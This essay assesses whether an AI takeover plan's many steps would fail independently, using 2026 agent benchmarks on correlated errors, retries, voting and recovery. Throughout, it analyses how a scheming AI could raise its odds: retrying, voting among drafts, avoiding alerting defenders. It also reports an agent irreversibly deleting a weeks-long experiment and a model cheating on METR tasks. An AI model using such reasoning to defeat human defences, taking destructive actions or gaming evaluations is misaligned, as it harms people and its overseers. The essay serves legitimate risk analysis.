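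Specialised AIs could produce a similar effect. Suppose half of them never fail at the first ten steps of a plan but fail 10% of the time at each of the other ten, while the other half have the opposite strengths. The average success rate is 95% at every step, but each AI completes the plan only 35% of the time. Averaging over cases doesn't raise the plan's chance of success because the AIs that are better at some steps are worse at others.

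The most obvious reason for later steps to become harder is that people notice what the AI has already done. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at the first step, but each success alerts its opponents and lowers its chance at the next step by half a percentage point. By the 20th and last step, its chance is 85.5%, and the whole plan succeeds 13% of the time. Testing each step against unsuspecting opponents would not reveal this decline, because the AI would succeed 95% of the time at every step.

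A step could instead count as successful only if the plan can still work afterwards. If the AI steals money but sets off an investigation that is certain to stop the plan, the theft would then count as a failure. Lin and colleagues note that under this definition, a successful step can't doom a later one. But an observer usually can't tell at the time whether a plan can still work, so these success rates are much harder to measure.

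Opponents can cause both kinds of dependence, because an early success suggests that they are careless but may also put them on alert. Suppose that in the good cases of the common-cause example, each success lowers the chance at the next step by half a percentage point, from 99.5% at the first step to 90% at the last. The plan's chance of success then falls from 81% to 30%. This is close to the product model's 36% only because the common cause happens to raise the chance about as much as the opponents' growing alertness lowers it.

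## Whether AI agents' errors are independent

Researchers can estimate an agent's chance of completing a long task by measuring its success rate at each step and multiplying the rates, or by having it attempt the whole task many times and counting the successes. If the product model is right, the two estimates should agree. Researchers compared them in 2026, and the agents usually succeeded more often than the product model predicted. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from correlated errors.

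### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

The largest comparison comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test built at the software company Postman. In it, 19 AI models did office jobs through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests. Each job begins with a request that has just failed, for example because a login token has expired. The agent has to read the error message, fix the problem and deliver a result. The models attempted 241 subtasks individually and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, five times each. All the subtasks in a chain belong to one simulated system, called a world, and later subtasks sometimes need results from earlier ones. A program grades each run by checking what the agent changed in the system and comparing its final answer with the correct one.

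The models passed 93% of the subtasks when run separately. Wan and colleagues predicted the success rate of each chain by multiplying the success rates of its separate subtasks. For chains of 20, the average prediction was 41%, but the models completed 74%. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were both about 84%, although this agreement hides large differences between worlds that cancel out. The gap between prediction and result then grew with chain length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes very close to the running example. It averaged 95% on separate subtasks, which gives a prediction of 35% for chains of 20, but it completed 73% of them.

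Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the average is higher than the product. One is that an agent's competence is correlated within a run, so a model that handles the early parts of a world tends to handle the later parts too. The other is that the grader doesn't check every subtask. Mixing strong models with weak ones would also raise the average above the product, as in the earlier examples of averaging over cases, but that isn't the reason here because they calculated the product separately for each model and each world.

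An agent working on a chain receives a single goal, which centres on the last subtask. The grader checks that subtask and only the earlier ones that later results depend on. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, so many of them must have skipped some subtasks. The prediction, however, is the product of all 20 success rates.

If errors are independent, a 41% chance of passing all 20 subtasks implies a chance of roughly 95.7% for each one. At that rate, an agent would pass seven subtasks 73% of the time, almost exactly the observed result. So the errors could be entirely independent if a typical chain required only about seven of its 20 subtasks. That number is plausible, since Wan and colleagues deliberately made dependencies between subtasks sparse.

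The choice of worlds adds to the doubt. The 74% comes from nine of the 11 worlds that have full-length chains. No model completed a 20-subtask chain in the other two, and including them lowers the result to 61%. Both belong to the group where the grader checked the most intermediate work, so they came closest to the premise that every step is necessary. But the grader there also required things that the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the instructions or because of their own limits.

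The gap of 33 percentage points is therefore better used as evidence against the product model as a whole, and can't be used to measure how correlated the errors were. Someone who multiplied the measured success rates of the 20 steps would have predicted 41% and been badly wrong, either because the errors were correlated or because the agents didn't need all the steps. A sceptic who lists the steps of a takeover plan could also wrongly assume that errors are independent or that every step is necessary.

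### Where the chains failed

In the nine worlds, 219 of 855 runs on 20-subtask chains failed. The published pass rates imply that the models completed 92% of runs in seven of the worlds but only 11% in the other two. This looks much more like a plan with one bad step than a plan with 20 slightly unreliable ones. The 74% average also depends heavily on which worlds were tested, because replacing one of the seven with a world as hard as the other two would lower it by about nine points.

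In 77% of the failed runs, the agent passed every check on the state of the system but then gave a final answer that the grader rejected, for example because it contained a wrong value or lacked a required field. Nearly all of these runs were in the two bad worlds. If the grader had checked only the state of the system, about 94% of the runs would have passed.

This is evidence against the assumption that all failures have equal consequences. A mistake in a subtask that nothing depended on had no effect on the result, while a missing field in the final answer made the whole run fail. Whether a mistake is fatal also depends on the purpose of the work. If a customer asks for a meter reading, an agent that finds the right number but reports the wrong one is no use to them. An AI pursuing its own plan may not have to report to anyone, but it would still have to pass results from one stage to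 the next, and errors in passing them on could be as damaging as they were in the test.

### Errors that follow errors

Another way to look for dependence is to check whether the wrong steps in an agent's run cluster together. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, most of them from software engineering and computer terminal tasks (which they call "computer use"). In these two fields, they had a label for every step. They count a step as wrong if it commits the agent to something, was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any route to a solution. A run with a wrong step can still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

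| Field | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Independent errors would make the two columns equal. Instead, a wrong step is 11 to 14 times as likely after another wrong step.

Error-free runs are more likely than the product model implies, as in the earlier example of an AI that fails more often after its first error. If the two rates for software engineering stay constant, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, close to the 5% in the running example. Multiplying the average success rate over 20 steps gives a 37% chance of an error-free run. The chain rule uses only the 3.0% error rate and gives 54%. For computer use, the average gives 9% and the chain rule gives 34%.

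Clusters also don't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose that 5% of runs are on very hard tasks, where the agent gets each step wrong 64% of the time, and the rest are on easy tasks, where it gets each step wrong 2% of the time. Within each task, the steps are independent. Across all the runs, a step would still be wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a right one, nearly the same as in the software runs. These rates differ only because a wrong step means the task is probably a hard one.

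In this example, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 63% if errors cluster in hard tasks, 54% if errors cause more errors, and 37% under the product model. Error-free runs are therefore more common under both explanations than under the product model. The explanations differ more on the effect of correcting the agent's first mistake. This should prevent many later mistakes if errors cause errors, but if the task is simply hard, the agent will soon make another.

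Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how easily one can mistake a task's difficulty for something that happened during a run. They examined programs that watch an agent and predict whether it will fail. The usual score for such a program is the chance that it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 50%. In one of their examples, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that ignores what happens during a run and gives each run its task's failure rate scores 90% across all 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task, it scores 50% because it gives them all the same number.

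In the data studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual score were between different tasks or different models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 94.5%. On comparisons between attempts by the same model at the same task, programs given the early part of a run scored between 50% and 55%. Scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents.

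These results concern whole runs, so they don't prove that difficulty explains the clusters of wrong steps. They do suggest that the early part of a run gives little indication of how it will end. Early mistakes may seldom be decisive, or they may be hard to recognise. Rahman and colleagues found some support for the second possibility when they asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in a run. On software and computer tasks, the best model found it less than a third of the time.

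### Whether one error causes the next

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones by adding errors while keeping the task the same. The task required no planning. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and on each turn it got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an addition as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

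The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record was clean, got worse when it contained errors. The additions were the same in every condition, so their difficulty can't explain this. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

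The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models were further trained with rewards for getting the task right, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and they seemed to do each addition without referring to their earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier history helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully remove the effect.

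Agents for long tasks now generally use reasoning, so this experiment is weak evidence that their errors lead to more errors in the same way. But the experiment also tests only one way an error can lead to others, which is that the model imitates it. A wrong total in the record does no harm otherwise. If an agent deletes a file that it will need later, the file is gone however carefully the agent reasons afterwards. An agent can also reason well from a false belief and make a series of bad decisions. The Qwen3 result is not evidence that reasoning prevents these kinds of errors from causing more.

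Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied errors in more realistic work, using data from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times with software such as email, calendars and databases. Lee focused on the 515 cases in which a model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, and counted a call to any other tool as unusual. After an unusual call, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

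Wang and colleagues sort the evidence that errors lead to errors by how well it supports a causal claim. They put Lee's finding in the stronger group, with the experiment on planted errors, because Lee's analysis holds the model and the task fixed. But the finding deserves less confidence than the experiment, because an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. The same pattern appeared in runs that succeeded, where the increase was 20.7 points, compared with 24.7 in runs that failed. Streaks can also occur without any mistake, since an agent that needs to read five files will probably call the same tool five times in a row. Lee's calculation allows for some runs using more unusual tools overall, but not for stretches within a run that need a particular tool.

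Lee also compared how closely successful and failed runs kept to the usual tools over the course of each run. The two groups did not reliably differ in the first half, and a clear difference appeared only near the end. If that measure is a good guide, few of these runs failed because of a single early mistake. Lee acknowledges that a hidden factor might affect both tool choice and success, and proposes an experiment that would split an agent's run in two partway through and steer only one branch back towards the usual tools.

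Wang and colleagues treat most of the remaining evidence as observational. They cite an older agent built on GPT-4 whose attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficulty could again explain the drop, because some files are harder to edit than others. In their own study, 26 of the 95 failed runs they examined had a second fault that had a separate cause and also contributed to the failure, which is a reason not to assume that all the errors in a run are linked.

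### Correlations between steps

The size of the correlation depends heavily on the kind of task. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The mathematics questions were at school level. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, mathematics questions in a single conversation, it was 0.089, which is small and might be due to chance, since one positive result in four tests isn't very surprising. For these unrelated questions, multiplying the success rates on each question gave a good estimate of how often the model got all four right.

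They found more dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find, move and use objects. A planning program calculates how many moves the agent still needs, and a step counts as right if it doesn't increase that number. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 512 attempts at 134 games. The table compares its results with those from the API chains.

| Test | Length | Product of the steps' success rates | Observed |
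|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, API chains | 2 subtasks | 84% | 84% |
| Wan and colleagues, API chains | 20 subtasks | 41% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues, household | 20 steps | 49% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues, household | 50 steps | 14% | 27% |

The household result is smaller but easier to interpret. The observed figure is the share of runs in which every step so far was right, so selective grading can't explain why it is above the product. Differences in difficulty between games explain part of the gap. The correlation between getting a step right and having got all the earlier steps right was 0.079 across all the games, but fell to 0.035 when Lin and colleagues compared attempts at the same game.

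The correlation also depends on what counts as a failed step. Within the same game, it rose from 0.035 to 0.178 when a right step meant any action the simulation allowed, and to 0.395 when a right step had to bring the agent closer to its goal. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had correlations of 0.021, 0.267 and 0.265 under the same three definitions, and the first of these could easily be zero. So no single figure describes how correlated an agent's errors are. A sceptic who estimates a success rate for each step of a plan would have to define success at a step before anyone could look up the right correlation.

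One set of results is lower than multiplying the steps would predict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested models on puzzles that involved rearranging items into a target order, where a single mistake ruins the solution. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If it had a 78% chance of completing each block of 10 moves, it would have solved 47% of the 30-move puzzles. It solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles that needed more than 50 moves, while the same calculation gives 29% for 50 moves.

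Guo and colleagues think that a model tracks the state of the puzzle less reliably as its reasoning gets longer, and they fit the results with an error rate that rises by about a tenth of a percentage point per move. They also found that an error makes another error more likely at the next step, but they note that their limit on error-free solutions doesn't depend on this. Longer puzzles may also be harder to plan. Either way, the hazard per move is higher in the longer puzzles, as a sceptic about long plans would expect. This increase matters less for agents that can use software. Across 12 models, accuracy on these puzzles was between 17% and 42% when the models reasoned unaided, and between 76% and 94% when they could use tools to track the state.

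### Tests without an opponent

None of these tests includes anyone who is trying to stop the agent. Wan and colleagues also banned hidden obstacles. An agent must be able to learn about every requirement from the documentation or a truthful error message, because otherwise the test would reward reckless guessing. This rule makes sense for measuring skill with APIs, but people defending themselves against a takeover would have no reason to follow it, and they might deliberately give the AI misleading signs of success.

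The agents' actions also had few consequences outside the test. In the sample that Wang and colleagues studied, no run changed a shared system or one belonging to a third party. Nobody could become suspicious of what an agent had done or carelessly overlook it, so the tests leave out both ways in which an opponent can link the steps of a plan. A positive correlation in API chains or household games therefore doesn't show whether carelessness or growing alertness would matter more in a takeover.

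Causes inside the agent should carry over better. A missing skill, for example, would cause trouble whether or not anyone opposed the AI. So the steps of a takeover plan are unlikely to be independent, and a sceptic who multiplies average success rates needs a reason to think that growing resistance will cancel the positive correlation between them. But that correlation helps the AI only on average. A takeover attempt would be like a single new API world, and the AI might not know whether it resembled the seven good ones or the two bad ones.

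Errors may also look less persistent in automatically graded tasks than they would be in other work. Rahman and colleagues report that agents got less useful feedback in computer use than in software engineering, which may partly explain why one wrong step was more often followed by another in computer use. If so, errors could persist even longer in work with slow feedback, such as persuading officials or judging what a rival knows.

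A more relevant test would put agents in a long simulated contest against defenders who can notice earlier moves and respond to them. Researchers would grade every step, repeat the same scenario many times, and record how often an agent succeeds at each step after succeeding at all the earlier ones. The chain rule uses these conditional rates, which would reflect how careless or alert the defenders are as well as the agent's own weaknesses.

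## Whether failed steps can be repeated

The product model gives an AI only one attempt at each step, but some failed steps can be repeated, just as a person who dials a wrong number can dial again. A retry can save the plan if the AI notices the failure, the failure hasn't already ended the plan, and the next attempt works. How often all three conditions hold can affect the plan's chance of success more than the number of steps does.

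### One retry per step

In the running example, a plan has 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds 36% of the time. Suppose the AI can retry any failed step once, and the second attempt also succeeds 95% of the time, regardless of why the first one failed. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time. On average, the AI makes about one extra attempt over the whole plan.

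A second chance helps much less if it means restarting the whole plan. Two independent attempts at all 20 steps succeed at least once only 59% of the time, because a restart repeats the steps that went well, and they could fail this time. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models solving multi-part problems. One run may get the first part right and another run the second, without any run solving the whole problem.

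Retries are rarely as good as in this example. Write d for the share of failures that the AI notices while it can still recover, and s for the chance that a second attempt works after the first has failed. Then:

P(getting past the step) = p + (1 − p) × d × s

With independent retries and no missed failures, d is 1 and s is 0.95. If the AI notices and survives only half of its failures, d is 0.5 and the plan succeeds 59% of the time. More retries hardly raise this figure, because the other half of the failures end the plan. The AI has to repair about a third of its failures for the plan to succeed half the time, and about nine in ten for it to succeed 90% of the time.

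Agents are more likely to notice a failure when it is obvious. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made agents' tools malfunction. The agents reported 91% of obvious errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked believable. If d took these values in the running example and retries were independent, the plan would succeed 87% of the time with obvious errors and 64% of the time with believable wrong values.

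An agent can also mistake a success for a failure. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks on this problem. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a request that was still in progress or had arrived twice in 56% to 74% of episodes. Labelling each request so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%, but this works only if the receiving system supports such labels.

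The version of the sceptic's argument that doesn't require the steps to be independent already allows for retries, so a success rate measured on single attempts is too low to use in it.

### Causes that a retry shares

Whatever made the first attempt fail may still be there for the second. Engineers have the same problem with backup components, since a power cut or a design fault can disable a component and its backup together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, describe the usual way of handling this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failures into two groups. A share β of them have a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every backup as well. The rest are independent. If a component fails with probability q and has one backup, then approximately:

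P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

A retry can be treated as the backup. If β is 20%, shared causes account for one percentage point of the 5% failure rate, and the other four points are independent. Both attempts at a step then fail 1.16% of the time, and the 20-step plan succeeds 79% of the time. The table gives the result for other values of β, assuming the AI notices and survives every failure.

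| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 36% | 36% |

Even a modest β soon makes further retries pointless, because retries only help with independent failures. If β is 20% and the AI fails to notice half of its failures, one retry per step raises the plan's chance of success only to 53%.

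For industrial equipment, β is usually small. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, ranges from 0.1% for a system with the best marks on every item to 30% for one with the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen list factors that make components fail together, including shared design, software, procedures, staff and location. When an AI repeats a step, the new attempt shares nearly all of these with the first, so its β could be well above the industrial range. Engineers lower β by separating components and making them different, and an AI could similarly switch to another method or give the step to another model.

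The beta-factor model can also underestimate the chance that a retry succeeds, because a failed attempt may reveal what went wrong. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent can read an error message and fix the problem, which could make its second attempt more reliable than its first. The models tested in APIFlow-Bench usually recovered this way, although the error messages in that test were always accurate.

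Retrying is less likely to help an agent if the cause of the failure is in its own plan. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. They based these judgements on reading the records and did not run the agents again.

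### Mistakes that take time to do damage

Many mistakes do no harm at first, and the agent may get several chances to correct them. Wang and colleagues model this by classing runs as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a chance r of becoming clean again.

Suppose 1,000 runs start clean and r is 25%. After one step, 970 are clean and 30 are contaminated. At the next step, about seven or eight of the 30 recover, one or two fail and 21 stay contaminated, while another 29 clean runs pick up an error. Repeating this calculation for 100 steps gives the share of runs that haven't failed:

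| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Runs surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 77% |

When r is 25%, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at any step, so it recovers from about five in six errors. This lowers the long-run hazard from 3% per step to about 0.5%, although the agent makes mistakes as often as before. Among surviving runs, about one in eleven still carries an error at step 100, compared with more than half without recovery.

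The result depends just as much on how quickly errors become fatal. If contaminated runs fail 25% of the time at each step instead of 5%, an r of 25% gives only 24% survival. An AI has time to correct a mistake in a document nobody will read for a month, but it may have very little time after setting off an alarm.

The numbers are illustrative, and every error in the model has the same chance of repair at every step. In practice, an agent might correct a typing mistake immediately but never discover that it has misunderstood its task.

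### How often agents recover from mistakes

In 72% of the 95 failed runs, something in the record, such as a tool's output or a message from another agent, contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

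In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so they soon got stuck again.

These figures can't give a recovery rate, because Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that failed. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 1,000 runs and repair it in 900, which then succeed. Someone who studies only the other 100 will find no successful repairs, even though the recovery rate is 90%. So the finding that no response removed the error is roughly what we would expect whatever the true rate is. The 72% figure is more informative, because it shows that most of these failures could be noticed. But an AI annotator made the judgements, and some agents had no chance to respond. In about 16 of the runs, a model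 provider's content filter crashed the system, which then gave an answer that no agent had written.

Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so their data can show how often agents recover from mistakes. Among runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5%. In the running example, at least one step fails in 64% of attempts. If the AI rescued 30.5% of those, the plan would succeed 55% of the time instead of 36%.

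But the average combines very different results from different kinds of work. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because failed tests and error messages led them to a fix. In computer terminal tasks, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, which left the agents unable to make a repair they could confirm. The running example would succeed 82% of the time with the software rate and 48% with the terminal rate. About three-quarters of the runs came from terminal tasks, so a different mix would have given a quite different average.

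The 30.5% also leaves out the easiest repairs, so it is closer to a recovery rate for serious mistakes. A mistyped command that the agent corrects a moment later wouldn't normally count as a mistake here, because it doesn't lead away from every route to a solution. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and Rahman and colleagues analysed those separately.

Agents rarely found their mistakes without help, catching the first one in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Some mistakes could no longer be undone by the time anyone could notice them. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some happened in runs that solved the task. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running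 for weeks. This run would pass a test that grades the final result, but in a secret plan such a loss could lead people to investigate.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

If attempts at a task were independent, even an unreliable model would soon succeed by trying again. Wan and colleagues had 19 models attempt each of 467 tasks five times, starting afresh each time. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 88.4% of single attempts. Five independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success, but the model passed 92.3% of the tasks at least once, the best result of any model, and failed all five attempts at the other 7.7%.

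About two-thirds of the model's failures were on tasks it never passed. This somewhat overstates the problem, because 18 of the tasks, which no model passed, may have had inadequate instructions. Without them, the share is about half. With these shares as β in the running example, one retry per step would raise the plan's chance of success from 36% to between 50% and 60%, compared with 95% if retries were independent.

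The same pattern appears in how often models passed a task on all five attempts. For the leading models, this rate was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their single-attempt average, so they mostly passed a task every time or failed it every time. Weaker models were less consistent and had more to gain from trying again. GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of single attempts. It passed 42.2% of tasks on all five attempts, but at least 85% on one or more. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks passed at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share passed every time ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

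Retrying therefore helps a careless model more than a careful one whose remaining failures come from things it can't do. The experiment may understate the gain from retrying, because each attempt began with no memory of the last. It may also overstate the gain, because in real work an earlier attempt can leave damage behind. Wan and colleagues write that an agent whose requests have side effects "does not get free retries".

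An agent also has to know which of its attempts worked. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to judge agents' runs and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer terminal tasks, choosing among five attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gain was smaller on a set of software tasks, where choosing among about three attempts raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%.

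### Checking and voting

Suppose an AI checks its result at each step, tries again if the check rejects it, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. Liu and colleagues show that extra attempts make the AI less likely to run out of chances but do nothing about wrong results that pass the check. If each attempt has a chance ρ of rejection, a share α of accepted results are wrong, and the limit is R attempts per step, then:

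P(all n steps are right) ≥ ((1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α))ⁿ

In their example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the AI may try each step up to 12 times. If only 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, the AI has at least a 95.6% chance of getting every step right, and it needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, that minimum falls to 36%, and unlimited retries would raise it only to 37%. The formula gives the exact chance, rather than a minimum, when wrong results that pass the check can't be repaired. Over a long plan, a better check can then help far more than extra attempts.

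An AI that has no separate way to check a step can compare several of its own answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, for one move at a time, and each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then made that move. It finished the puzzle without an error.

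If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting, then with a required lead of k votes:

P(the right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a 0.1% error rate, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a billion. The whole solution would then have about a 99.9% chance of being correct, compared with less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ without voting. In the running example, a three-vote lead at each step would raise the plan's success rate from 36% to 99.7%.

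Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent and the right answer is the most likely one. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Many of these shared errors came with very long or badly formatted answers, so the system discarded such answers. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task. Voting can even make a hard step worse, because it favors whichever answer is more common. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its success rate to 23%.

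The steps also have to be small. If one request covered 1,000 moves and each move were 99% reliable, the whole answer would be correct only 0.004% of the time, and two answers would almost never match. The Towers of Hanoi is easy to divide because every move has one right answer under the given strategy, and a program can immediately tell whether two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people or AIs could divide in this way.

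Most importantly, the votes had no effect on the puzzle until the system chose a winner. An AI planning a takeover could likewise draft a message to an official 50 times, compare the drafts and send the best one. This would remove many careless errors, so a sceptic shouldn't treat the error rate of a single draft as that of the whole step. But the AI can send the message only once, and if every draft rests on the same wrong idea of how the official will react, comparing them won't reveal it.

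### Repeating the whole plan

Even a plan that nearly always fails may succeed if there are enough attempts. Suppose each attempt at a takeover has a 0.1% chance of success. If 1,000 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they are fully correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail, it is still 0.1%. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but with full correlation that average comes from a 0.1% chance of 1,000 successes.

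Most real series of attempts would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society has a weakness that gives each attempt a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that no attempt can work. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is only about 10%. Attempts by copies of one AI would probably be closer to fully correlated, since the copies have the same skills and misconceptions and face many of the same defences. Using different AIs would help, but perhaps not much. In the test by Wan and colleagues, all 19 models failed the same 18 tasks, although unclear instructions may have been the reason.

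A failed attempt can also alert the people it was aimed at, who may then prevent further attempts. If each failure has a 1% chance of leading people to prevent all further attempts, the chance that any of the 1,000 independent attempts succeeds falls from 63% to 9%. If each failure has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of success falls to 1%. This supports titotal's expectation that failed early attacks would protect people from later ones, provided that people recognise the attacks and respond effectively. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would not make clumsy attacks that people could survive and learn from, so any warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People could still respond to such a warning by not developing stronger systems. If they only defended against the kind of attack they had seen, a more capable AI might find a way around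 those defences.

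## How success changes with task length and reliability

An agent's success rate on whole tasks already reflects what it gains from retries and loses from errors that lead to more errors. Researchers can therefore give agents tasks of different lengths and measure how quickly success falls, instead of estimating a success rate for each step. The product model predicts both how success falls as tasks get longer and how much longer the tasks can get when the agent makes fewer errors. The second prediction is a problem for the sceptic.

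### METR's time horizon

Most of the data comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and the AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

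Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on a technology site, lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
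| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The file has no figures for the stronger models released since then, partly because they are hard to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. It also considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, since only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for the long tasks. ErnestScribbler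 (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do anything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The human times are based on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

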